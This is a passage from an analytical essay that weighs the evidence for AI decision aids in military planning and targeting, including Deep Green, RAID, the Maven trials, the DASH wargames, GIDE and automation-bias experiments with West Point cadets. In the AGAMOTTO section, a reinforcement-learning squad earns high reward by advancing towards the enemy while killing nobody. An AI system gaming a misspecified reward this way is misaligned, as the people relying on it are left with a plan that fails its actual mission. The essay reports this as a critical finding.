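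This is decent evidence that the bookkeeping works, but little else, because the simulated battle ran on the same kind of simulator that the prototype used for its forecasts, and the prototype received complete and correct reports. Hill designed but did not build a component to fill the gaps between real reports by dead reckoning, which assumes that a unit has carried on as it was last seen. Filling those gaps is arguably the hard part. An enemy company that can drive at 20 km/h may be anywhere within 10 km after half an hour without a sighting, and within 20 km after an hour, an area four times as large. If the software plots the company as one point, the forecast starts from a more precise position than anyone actually knows. When a similar company turns up somewhere, the software must also determine whether it is the missing one or another. If it gets this wrong, the simulated battle will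 have one company too few or too many.

The user sees the likelihood of each branch as one of four colours, from black for very unlikely to green for likely. The colours are easy to read but leave out a lot of detail. Hill noticed that one node kept a high overall likelihood even though one of its units was far from its planned position, because the other units were roughly in place. That score is reasonable if the stray unit is one tank company among many, but if it is carrying the only bridging equipment, the branch is impossible.

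A wrong assumption about the enemy's goals is harder to spot. Before the battle, the user tells the software what ground the enemy wants, by when, and how much it cares about its own losses and those it inflicts. The software bases all the enemy's simulated moves on this. If the user says the enemy wants to take ground when it only wants to delay the advance and keep its army intact, the software will keep simulating attacks that the enemy doesn't intend to make. Hill sensibly suggested, for future work, running the simulation with different enemy goals to see which best matched the incoming reports.

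### Deep Green

Surdu later managed Deep Green, a program for which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sought proposals in 2007. Its aim, quoted in Washington Technology's *DARPA seeks industry ideas for 'Deep Green'* (2007), was to ensure that a commander "rarely reaches a point on the operation at which he has no options". Before work began, Surdu explained the design in *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, an article in the magazine of AFCEA, a military communications association.

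People would supply the options, and the software would explore their possible outcomes. An officer would sketch a plan on a screen and explain it aloud, and a program called Commander's Associate would turn the sketch and speech into a plan that a computer could simulate. Another program, Blitzkrieg, would simulate the options for all sides. Crystal Ball would use reports from the real operation to update the likelihood of each simulated future, and would alert the staff when a decision was coming up or when they were heading for a future with too few options.

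Blitzkrieg was the most unusual part. Surdu wanted the software to generate futures that differed in kind, whereas an ordinary combat model runs the same fight hundreds or thousands of times and gives a spread of casualties, mostly around the middle. When two forces met, one might collapse quickly, one might break off and leave the winner to decide whether to chase it, or both might fall back after heavy losses. The software would estimate how likely each outcome was and continue simulating from there.

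The number of possible futures grows very quickly. Three friendly options against three enemy options make nine pairings. If each pairing can end in three ways, there are 27 futures, and after another round of choices there are 729. The first-year goal was to analyse three options per side in under 30 minutes, and the third-year goal was to do it in three minutes. USC Viterbi's *Beyond Chess* (2008) describes how the system might recruit extra computers if a problem was too hard or too urgent. Charles River Analytics won a contract to design a display that would help people take in large numbers of possible outcomes at once. This was a more ambitious way to show uncertainty than Hill's four colours, though officers would have to be able to make sense of it under pressure.

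Surdu did not give a formula for how Crystal Ball would update its likelihoods. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old probability of each future by the chance of seeing the new report if that future were the true one, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

$$P(F_i \mid \text{report}) = \frac{P(\text{report} \mid F_i)\,P(F_i)}{\sum_j P(\text{report} \mid F_j)\,P(F_j)}$$

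In this invented example, a staff has simulated enemy attacks in the north, centre and south. Drone footage shows tanks on the central road and, later, enemy engineers laying a large minefield in front of their own positions, which an army about to attack would rarely do.

| Simulated future | At the start | Chance of seeing the tanks | After the tanks | Chance of seeing the minefield | After the minefield |
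| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack in the north | 50% | 20% | 29% | 1% | 9% |
| Attack in the centre | 30% | 60% | 53% | 5% | 85% |
| Attack in the south | 20% | 30% | 18% | 1% | 6% |

The software now puts the probability of an attack in the centre at 85%, although the minefield suggests that the enemy is digging in and won't attack at all. Nobody simulated that future, so it cannot gain any probability, and the software assigns nearly all the probability to whichever wrong future fits the reports least badly. More data would not help, but it would help to warn the commander that the software had calculated a very low probability for the second report before it arrived (about 3% across all three futures). Such a low figure strongly hints that the list of simulated futures is missing something. Surdu's hope that commanders would still have options whichever way the enemy took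 them therefore seems too optimistic, because it holds only for directions that a person or program had included.

Deep Green's clearest result was a better way to draw plans. Its interface, Sketch-Thru-Plan, lets a planner mark a spot on a map and say which unit belongs there. In a 2008 test, the underlying technology recognised 73% of 172 military symbols from the drawing alone, and 96% when people drew and spoke. In 2013, twelve soldiers who knew the Army's existing command software placed units and symbols on a map 235% faster with Sketch-Thru-Plan after half an hour of training. Several Army and Marine Corps organisations adopted it, largely for exercises and simulation. The gain was in clerical speed and is no evidence that Blitzkrieg or Crystal Ball could forecast a battle. It is less clear how far those two got or why the programme ended.

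### RAID and the problem of rewiring

DARPA's Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making programme (RAID), which began in the early 2000s, explored ways to anticipate enemy battle plans and propose tactical actions to friendly forces during a fight. *First-Year Report of ARL Director’s Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)* (Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues, 2021) reports that game-solving algorithms did best among the approaches RAID tried. These algorithms look for a move that holds up well against the opponent's strongest replies. This suits war better than assuming that the enemy follows a fixed plan, though the software still needs a list of the moves available to each side and a way to score the results. According to Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*, DARPA thought RAID's technology might help Deep Green generate courses of action and model brigade-level combat.

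Some of the Army Research Laboratory scientists who criticized RAID and similar projects in the 2021 report had worked on them. The scientists found that these systems worked well once somebody had described the problem precisely, but that every new weapon or tactic required a long and expensive manual revision of the description. The rules in rule-based systems multiplied and interacted unpredictably, and the list of legal moves in game-based systems became hopelessly convoluted. An enemy that keeps inventing weapons and tactics will therefore leave the model out of date even if it was right at the start, and the people maintaining it may be months behind.

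### Learning to fight in a simulator

Narayanan and colleagues wanted software to learn to solve the problem itself through reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions in a simulated world, gains points for good results and loses points for bad ones, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. Their scenario was Tiger Claw, in which a US task force must cross a dry riverbed, destroy an enemy force and seize an objective. They rebuilt it in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, replacing the game's science-fiction units with military symbols and adjusting speeds and weapon ranges.

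The program earned 10 points for getting a unit across the riverbed or destroying an enemy platoon, and lost 10 for each friendly platoon destroyed. After training on 8,000 simulated battles, it played 100 more, scoring slightly better and losing fewer troops than a human player who had played ten. The team trained a separate version on hundreds of thousands of battles in a faster military simulator, also named OpSim. One run completed 482,000 battles in 36 hours, compared with the 78 days it would have taken without parallel computing. This version lost about 0.5 units on average, while a commander program that followed rules written by Army experts lost about 4. The trained program learned to fight with its tanks and armoured infantry and keep its vulnerable units out of the way.

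These results show that a program can find sensible tactics without anyone writing them down. They are much weaker evidence of how it would do against a real enemy. A fixed script or the game's built-in bot controlled the opponent in StarCraft II, so the program may have learned to exploit habits that no real commander has. The researchers also estimated how much damage each StarCraft unit could do and take, to keep the fight balanced, and those estimates determine which tactics win. The project itself left open whether the program would cope with details that were new to it.

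The points also set the relative value of friendly and enemy platoons, which a commander might want to decide. With 10 points for each platoon, trading one friendly platoon for one enemy platoon leaves the score unchanged. A general who is short of troops would value the friendly platoon more, but cannot see the weighting in the finished plan, and changing it means training the program again. Such a program also doesn't give the probability that an action will work. A staff could simulate the plan a hundred times and look at the spread of results, but the spread would reflect only the kinds of bad luck included in the simulator.

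### Language models

COA-GPT, a 2024 prototype from the same laboratory, used a language model to draft plans from a description of the mission. It produced its first drafts within seconds, revised them when a commander objected, and simulated them in a StarCraft II battle. Language models have since improved so much that its scores are mainly of historical interest. The approach does make it easier to add new weapons, because a planner can describe one in a sentence without any retraining.

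Maven now has language models as well. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the Pentagon's mapping agency, has described them helping analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action, and finding patterns over time in thousands of detections. Interpreting intent is a difficult kind of prediction, and a language model has no explicit model of the enemy that an officer could open and correct. Its assumptions come from its training text and from whatever the user and the data store supply, so it can use an outdated position in the store to predict confidently where the enemy is heading. A "likely" or "70%" in its answer needs checking against outcomes, like any other confidence score.

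The model behind a decision aid can also change while the aid is in use. Maven's language functions ran on Anthropic's Claude until at least early 2026, when a contract dispute led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and require its vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Palantir says its software can work with many different models. This is probably true of the technical integration, but test results for how well one model drafts plans or interprets intent do not apply to its replacement.

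### AGAMOTTO

Most of these systems are for large headquarters. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a West Point prototype for leaders of small units, who plan with little help and often in only a few hours. The prototype connects the Tactical Assault Kit, a map application US forces already use, to a combat simulator containing a detailed copy of a mock village at the Army's desert training centre in California.

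In its simulation mode, the leader draws a route on the map, the software copies the squad and route into the simulator, and the leader watches the simulated squad walk the route. This worked, but the simulated squad can't send scouts ahead, fly a drone, call for artillery or take cover inside a building, so the simulation omits much of what a real squad would do in a village. Corbett still thinks it is useful for estimating how long a move will take and at what range the shooting will start, which seems reasonable.

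The other mode is meant to generate a better plan by reinforcement learning. Corbett tested it on a very simple battle, in which one squad of about ten soldiers attacks another and both have only small arms. He used a gaming computer costing $4,000 to $5,000, because a small unit might have one, and allowed six hours to produce a plan. Early attempts took more than eight hours. After Corbett ran the simulation at 50 times normal speed, all five versions of the training finished in time, but none produced a plan that met the standard for success.

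| Version of the training | Average reward | Minutes | Enemy kills per episode | Friendly losses per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 7.75 | 229 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning rate | 1.77 | 209 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter time horizon | 8.66 | 212 | 0 | 0 |
| No separate rewards for squad kills and losses | 2.04 | 211 | 1 | 0.5 |

The mission was to destroy the enemy squad, but the three versions with the highest rewards killed nobody, and the only version that killed anyone had one of the lowest rewards. A leader who saw only the reward would have picked a plan that killed nobody. According to Corbett, the program failed because it settled too early on a mediocre solution. The scoring may have made this easy. The squad earned 0.002 points for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy, or up to 10 points over an episode's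 5,000 steps. Killing all ten enemy soldiers earned 9.5, so a squad could score well by walking towards the enemy for a long time.

Corbett concludes that reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to be enough, and proposes to start from the leader's own plan. One candidate method, advantage-weighted actor-critic, imitates example actions but gives each one a weight of

$$e^{A/\lambda}$$

where *A* is how much better the program estimates the action to be than its usual behaviour in that situation, and λ sets how strongly this counts. With λ at 1, an action with an advantage of 1 gets 2.7 times the weight of an average one. The program would keep the good parts of the leader's plan and look for improvements on the rest. Corbett has not tested this yet. It would probably save a lot of time, because the squad would no longer begin by wandering at random through a huge map. It might also keep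 the search close to the leader's first idea, including any mistake in it about where the enemy is.

AGAMOTTO works from an assumed enemy position. If the enemy squad is one street over, a plan optimised against the assumed position could be worse than a cautious, unoptimised one. Corbett wants the display to show a range of outcomes for different enemy routes, intentions and strengths, but notes that the Army's command software has no effective way to show uncertainty. The plan can also go out of date, because the training runs took between two and a half and four hours and an enemy squad can cross a village in minutes. Unless the software can train against many possible enemy positions in advance, or retrain very quickly, a single sighting just before the attack could make the plan obsolete.

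## What exercises and staff trials measured

### Twenty people for two thousand

The best-known measurement of an AI decision aid comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps used Maven and roughly 20 people to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell, reputed to be the most efficient targeting cell in US military history, had the help of more than 2,000 people.

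The corps reached this level through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers rehearse the whole targeting process, starting with basic simulations and working up to live rounds against practice targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that the first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well. Developers then revised the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises. The 20-person result dates from 2022. When soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, the developers improved the algorithm.

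This is impressive, but the comparison is loose. *The Iraqi File*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a 2003 targeting team that had to find Scud missiles and other mobile targets in a real war. The corps was firing at practice targets. The two headcounts also seem to cover different groups, since the 20 are the people in the cell, while the 2,000 include the staff who supported the earlier one. The 20 also exclude the engineers at the at least 21 companies that helped build Maven.

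Some of the saving may have little to do with AI. Without Maven, Army staffs that coordinate artillery and air strikes have no easy access to satellite images, so any software that delivered the images would have helped them. A better test would compare two similar cells with the same images, only one of which used Maven. Probasco relied on interviews and a visit to one development exercise, and left out details of how the corps uses Maven because it is still in operational use. The public therefore knows the headcounts but not how "performance" was measured. It could have meant targets per day, minutes per target or the share of correct identifications.

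If the corps matched the 2003 cell, it got about the same results with 1% of the people. That is a saving in labour. Targeting may well have become faster too, but the comparison with 2003 doesn't show that. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco nevertheless cite it as evidence that Maven can "accelerate" targeting. In Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, Palantir's chief architect for Maven, Chad Wahlquist, says that 20 people now do the work of 2,000 "in rapid succession as well".

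Army leaders aim to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to attack or dismiss. If all 20 people in a cell worked in parallel, each would have an average of 72 seconds per decision. If a second person had to check every decision, that would fall to 36 seconds for each decision or check.

### The DASH trials

The US Air Force has measured decision time directly in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. Participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to targets during a fight. The Air Force has broken command down into 52 decisions, and each of the three trials it held in 2025 covered one of them. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* reports that battle managers first work through a simulated battle with their usual tools to set a baseline. Software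 teams watch them, spend about two weeks writing AI tools for the decision, and test the tools in similar battles with the battle managers' help.

For DASH-1, in April 2025, four companies and an Air Force team wrote tools to help American and Canadian battle managers decide which actions were possible, permissible and desirable toward something on the battlefield. The actions ranged from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the Air Force's own account, quotes an "initial analysis" by the officer in charge, which found that people using the tools took a seventh of the time to decide, on average. It also reported that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people working alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human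 error".

DASH-2, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon for a target, which can mean combining a bomb on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft and a data link. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude says that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The outlet calculates that the AI was 400 times faster per plan, at 0.8 seconds compared with 320. A commander's wait for the full set of options fell by a factor of about 120.

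Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team that leads the trials, gave a much smaller figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). He said the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster. One airman who took part put the baseline at about ten minutes, which would put the machines' time at about 38 seconds. The officers may have timed different tasks or tools. All these figures show a large reduction in time, but a headquarters should not plan around any one of them.

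The accounts also differ on how many of the plans were usable. Claude says that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and had subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people. It also says that one tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and that a single correction would have raised this to more than 90%. Both accounts could be true, since people under pressure also write plans that would not work.

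How long it takes to recognise a usable plan matters more than how many there are. A crew could check all ten of the AI's plans in the time it would need to write three by hand, if each check took no more than about 95 seconds. If 70% of the plans are valid and the crew needs only one, it will find one after checking 1.4 plans on average. The tool therefore saves a lot of time when errors are easy to spot, but the errors Claude describes take expertise to notice.

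Generating more solutions soon stops helping. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent an hour reading them would have about 0.6 seconds for each. In practice, people will look at the few that the software ranks highest, so the quality of the ranking matters more than the number of solutions.

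The tools suggested options that people would have missed. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that his first thought was to investigate an object with an RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft, but that a space-based sensor might do the job without endangering a crew. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. People without that training have the most to gain from the software's suggestions, but they are also poorly placed to tell when one is wrong.

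In DASH-3, held in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel had to plan whole sequences of actions, such as an airstrike with its refuelling and electronic support, or moving aircraft whose base had been damaged. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI tools produced plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew something to build on.

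### What the DASH figures compare

The comparison is between the best of seven tools, at 97%, and people in general, at 48%. Picking the best tool after seeing the results overstates how good it is. If all seven tools really produced viable plans 80% of the time, and judges looked at 30 plans from each, the luckiest tool would still score close to 90% on average. Luck probably can't explain a gap as large as the one between 48% and 97%, but a commander who has to buy one tool in advance should expect less than 97%. The average across all seven tools would be more informative, as would the score of the best human crew.

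In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund acknowledged other differences between the human and software teams. The Air Force deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training and put them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone, including the software teams, received about 20 pages of guidance and data on weapons. People forgot or misremembered some of it, while the best tools retained all of it. The company behind the winning tool had also adjusted every spreadsheet beforehand and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

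These are not good reasons to dismiss the result, because war also puts tired people in unfamiliar situations, and remembering 20 pages of data perfectly is a real advantage. The tidied data is a bigger problem. In a real headquarters, somebody would have to clean the data as it arrived, and the comparison should include those hours. The commander may not mind if this work is done before the battle, but new information that arrives during the battle must be cleaned too.

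The order of the runs may have helped the tools in DASH-1. Crews fought the first battle without AI and a similar one with it, so they had more practice when they used the software. The developers had also spent the sprint watching that kind of battle and talking to the crews. Having half the crews start with the software would separate the effect of practice from the effect of the tool, and adding a final scenario that the developers had never seen would show how well their work carries over to new situations. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz of the squadron that hosts DASH told DefenseScoop that it was "true experimentation" and not a test that people expect to pass. That approach is sensible for developing software, but it makes the numbers weaker evidence of how the software would perform in service.

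In the trials before DASH-3, some tools gave wrong answers because the Air Force had not supplied weather data, though a person would have thought to consider the weather. The DASH-3 simulation still could not fully include weather, so staff introduced events such as airfield closures by hand. In that trial, Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (plausible but false output from a language model). This is encouraging, though clean, human-checked data is one of the better-known ways to prevent them.

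The Air Force organised the trials and judged which plans were viable. A plan can pass such a check because the aircraft have enough fuel and the weapons suit the target, and still fail because the enemy expects it. The published accounts describe a simulated enemy, but no human opponent who studied the AI's plans and tried to beat them. DASH-3 is therefore good evidence that software can assemble forces correctly and quickly, which is a large part of a battle manager's work, but much weaker evidence about whether the plans would win.

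DASH-3's viability figures also compare people against software, so they don't measure how well people decide with the software's help. The Air Force psychologist Elizabeth Frost predicts in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* (2026) that people and machines together will outperform either alone. She may be right, but people who got about half their own plans wrong in an unfamiliar scenario may not recognise the one machine plan in thirty that is wrong, and could replace a good plan with a worse one of their own.

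### How much of the process gets faster

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. If all 13 took equally long, doing this one instantly would shorten the whole by less than 8%. More generally, if a stage takes up a share *f* of the total time and software makes it *s* times faster, the share of the total that it saves is

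$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

If a 60-minute process includes a 16-minute planning stage, as in DASH-2, cutting that stage to eight seconds makes it 120 times faster. This shortens the whole process by (16/60) × (1 − 1/120), or about 26%, because the other 44 minutes are unaffected.

| Change to the 60-minute process | New total | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning takes 8 seconds | 44.1 min | 26% |
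| Planning takes no time at all | 44.0 min | 27% |
| Planning takes 8 seconds, and checking the plans adds 5 minutes | 49.1 min | 18% |
| Planning still takes 16 minutes, but everything else takes half as long | 38.0 min | 37% |

Once planning takes eight seconds, making it faster saves almost no time. A modest speedup in the rest of the process, if possible, would save more time than even a very large one in planning.

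In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger trial, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH), to speed up more of the process at once. It joined tools for the three decisions from the earlier trials into one sequence. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking (an assigned job, such as dealing with a target) a week earlier. With the tool, the team completed five or six in that time. If it handled them one after another, each took around ten minutes. That would be a saving of at least 80%, more than the team could get by speeding up a single 16-minute stage.

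This is the most promising of the Air Force's results because it covers more of the work, but it is one officer's estimate after a week of practice, during which developers sat behind the crew and changed the software. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that the analysis was still under way, and offered only "initial trends". If the team worked on several taskings at once, its output may also have risen more than the wait for each one fell, and the wait is what matters to a commander facing a single incoming missile.

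Sochia's figure also appears to leave out much of what happens next. As Ohlund points out, an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber action and must prepare the options for a general. Suppose a general needs 15 minutes to consider each set of options, and so can decide on four an hour. If the crew used to send one set an hour and now sends six, the backlog will grow by two sets every hour. The general will have to decide faster, delegate or let some of the options go out of date.

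The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, contains no figures for speed or viability. The host squadron's veterans wrote the scenarios, which included changes to the rules of engagement during the battle, and software measured each run as it happened. Ohlund wants future trials to present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would be closer to what commanders find hard, but judges would find it harder to agree on which plans are valid.

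### Days of warning

DASH concerned how to respond to situations and had little to do with forecasting them. The US military's boldest public claims about forecasting come from the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE). The experiments began in December 2020 under General Glen VanHerck, who led both US Northern Command and NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. The third experiment, in July 2021, involved all 11 US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces by region or function. In its scenario, a powerful rival threatened supply routes such as the Panama Canal.

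VanHerck told reporters afterwards that the tools let commanders act before events instead of reacting to them, and that the gain was "not minutes and hours, I'm talking days" (*NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing*, 2021). He explained that software counts the cars in a particular car park over time and learns what is normal. When the number changes by more than a set amount, the software alerts staff, who can then point a satellite at the site for a closer look.

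VanHerck said satellites and radars were already collecting the information, but nobody analysed it until later, if at all. About 98% of the raw data from one radar network went unexamined until software began processing all of it. If a satellite photographs a full car park on Monday and an analyst would not have opened the image until Thursday, software that flags it on Monday gives the commander three more days without predicting anything. In the decision window, this cuts the time needed to identify and report.

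Earlier observation is very useful, and may help more than a forecast, because it shows what is already happening. But someone still has to work out whether a full car park at a barracks means an exercise, an inspection or a war, which can't be determined from the number of cars alone. GIDE therefore supports the claim that AI can give commanders more time, but it is weak evidence that AI can predict what an enemy will decide.

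It is also hard to tell how reliable the warnings were. VanHerck gave the number of days in general terms, with no count of correct warnings, missed events or false alarms, and much of the experiment is classified, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021). False alarms could seriously burden staff. If software watches 2,000 sites and each looks unusual one day in a hundred for innocent reasons, staff will receive an average of 20 false alerts a day. Raising the alert threshold would reduce that number but delay some real warnings.

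VanHerck's most concrete example was hypothetical, by his own account, and did not come from the experiment. In Breaking Defense's *NORTHCOM Head To Press DoD Leaders For AI Tools*, he imagines getting three more days' notice of Russia's troop build-up near Ukraine in March 2021. He also says he wanted to show Pentagon leaders what was available and persuade them to adopt it quickly. He may well have been right about the tools' value, but someone making that case has little reason to dwell on false alarms.

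The third experiment mostly demonstrated coordination. NORAD and USNORTHCOM's *NORAD, USNORTHCOM lead 3rd Global Information Dominance Experiment* describes three stages. Participants first used AI to look for earlier warnings, then planned together around the disrupted supply routes, and finally tried software that proposed ways to deter or defend against an attack. All 11 commands used the same data and software, so if the Panama Canal closed, they could immediately discuss the consequences and see which ships and aircraft were ready.

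A reporter asked VanHerck whether such warnings could become self-fulfilling if people who were already worried about a rival interpreted the data to fit that worry. He replied that people still made all the decisions, and that earlier warning would make a crisis more stable because leaders could telephone the rival or position forces before they felt forced to escalate. A commander can reverse most of these preparations. A telephone call is much less likely than a fleet movement to look like the start of an attack. The experiment could not show whether a real rival would feel deterred or threatened.

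The series later turned to more practical matters. The Pentagon's AI office relaunched it in 2023, with the stated aims of finding the barriers that stop commands sharing data and showing how AI can improve their work (ExecutiveGov, 2023). After the thirteenth experiment, in April 2025, officials left some of the data-sharing equipment in the Pacific for use in real operations (DefenseScoop, 2025).

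The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the wider effort that DASH and GIDE both serve, which is to connect US forces. GAO's *Defense Command and Control*, published in April 2025, found that the Pentagon had no framework for tracking progress and had not yet shared the lessons of its experiments widely. It also found that overly strict classification was keeping commands from sharing data. Combatant commands told GAO that they lacked guidance on which projects to put first. Olson (2025) reports that the Pentagon mostly agreed with GAO's recommendations.

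## Experiments on how people use machine advice

The DASH trials mostly compared people against software. A commander will usually have both, so the result depends on whether people can tell good advice from bad. People with automation bias rely on machine advice more than its accuracy warrants, while people with algorithm aversion reject machine advice they should have followed. Reducing one can easily worsen the other, because a crew that learns to distrust its software will reject more of its correct answers as well as more of its errors.

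### Measuring the two errors

The usual method is to ask for an answer, show the person some advice, and let them change their mind. Suppose the aircraft on the screen is friendly and the advice contradicts the person's first answer:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly | Enemy | Enemy | Automation bias |
| Friendly | Enemy | Friendly | Correct rejection |
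| Enemy | Friendly | Friendly | Correct use |
| Enemy | Friendly | Enemy | Algorithm aversion |

If the advice agrees with the first answer, keeping that answer reveals nothing about how much the person trusts the adviser.

The measured rate of each error also depends on which trials are counted. Suppose the advice contradicts people in 100 trials and is wrong in 50 of them, and people switch to the wrong answer 5 times. Automation bias then occurs in 5% of all 100 trials, but in 10% of the 50 where it was possible. The second figure is more useful because the first falls whenever the software improves, even if people accept every error it makes.

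### Cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) used this method with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they did ten rounds with limits of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could revise their answer. Some advisers were described as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

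The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had been to university. They came from a sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries who did the same task in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). In that larger sample, people with the least AI background were the most averse to the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew more.

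Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials with advice from an algorithm | 516 | 1,592 |
| Automation bias | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice, if it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row adjusts for differences between the groups, including age, sex and AI background. On either measure of automation bias, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but accept they cannot prove it.

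Skill at the task may also explain the gap. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets got 77%. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice. The gap remains after the adjustment, which includes practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The groups also answered three years apart, and the cadets all came from one American institution.

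The aversion figures are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the algorithm contradicted the cadet's first answer, but the totals look too large for that. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and an algorithm gave advice in four of the nine conditions, so there should be about 524 trials with algorithmic advice of any kind. The table has 516. The advice was right about half the time, so it should have contradicted only about half of the first answers.

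If the table does include trials in which the algorithm agreed, many of the 229 "averse" cadets may have been right already. Cadets would have received correct advice in about 258 trials. If their first answers were as accurate as in practice, they needed that advice only about 59 times and took it about 29 times. By the same calculation, the public needed correct advice about 380 times and took it 78 times. On these rough assumptions, cadets refused correct advice about half the time when they needed it, and the public about four times in five. The reported finding that the two groups were equally averse is therefore much less secure than the finding on automation bias.

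Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it supposedly had not. The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. Relying more on an adviser described as well tested is sensible if the description is honest, but the cadets gained nothing by it here because both kinds of adviser were right equally often. A software vendor's exaggerated claim might have the same effect on them.

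The experiment probably also underestimates automation bias in real use, because people had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites earlier research in which this order reduced over-reliance, and notes that it slows people down. Maven's users may not have looked at a vehicle before they see a yellow box around it.

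The experiment's subjects were cadets, and commanders may respond differently. A colonel has spent decades taking responsibility for other people's lives but may have had less training with AI, and it is not obvious which difference matters more. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with sergeants and with officers in mid-career or later.

### Reliable software and careless users

More reliable software can produce more over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is probably because people stop checking after a long run of correct answers, when checking seems pointless. The comparison doesn't show whether accuracy itself causes the extra errors. Software that sometimes fails visibly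 may instead keep its users alert.

Suppose an aid gets 10 of every 100 recommendations wrong and its users catch eight of those errors, so two get through. A better version gets only two wrong, but its users have stopped checking and catch neither. They now accept every error instead of one in five, although two errors still get through and the users do much less work.

Checking less can be sensible. If each check takes 20 seconds and one recommendation in 50 is wrong, a crew spends almost 17 minutes checking for every error it could find. That is clearly worthwhile before a strike near civilians, but perhaps not before a routine delivery of rations. However, if the enemy finds a decoy that fools the software, the error rate might rise overnight from one in 50 to one in three, and a crew in the habit of not checking would be slow to notice.

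Missed alarms are even harder to catch, because users have nothing to check when a warning system issues no alert. The West Point experiment could not measure such errors, since participants could revise their answers only after receiving advice.

### Soldiers who distrust the machine

Other military experiments found little sign of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting aid (abstract reprinted in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage,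 and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

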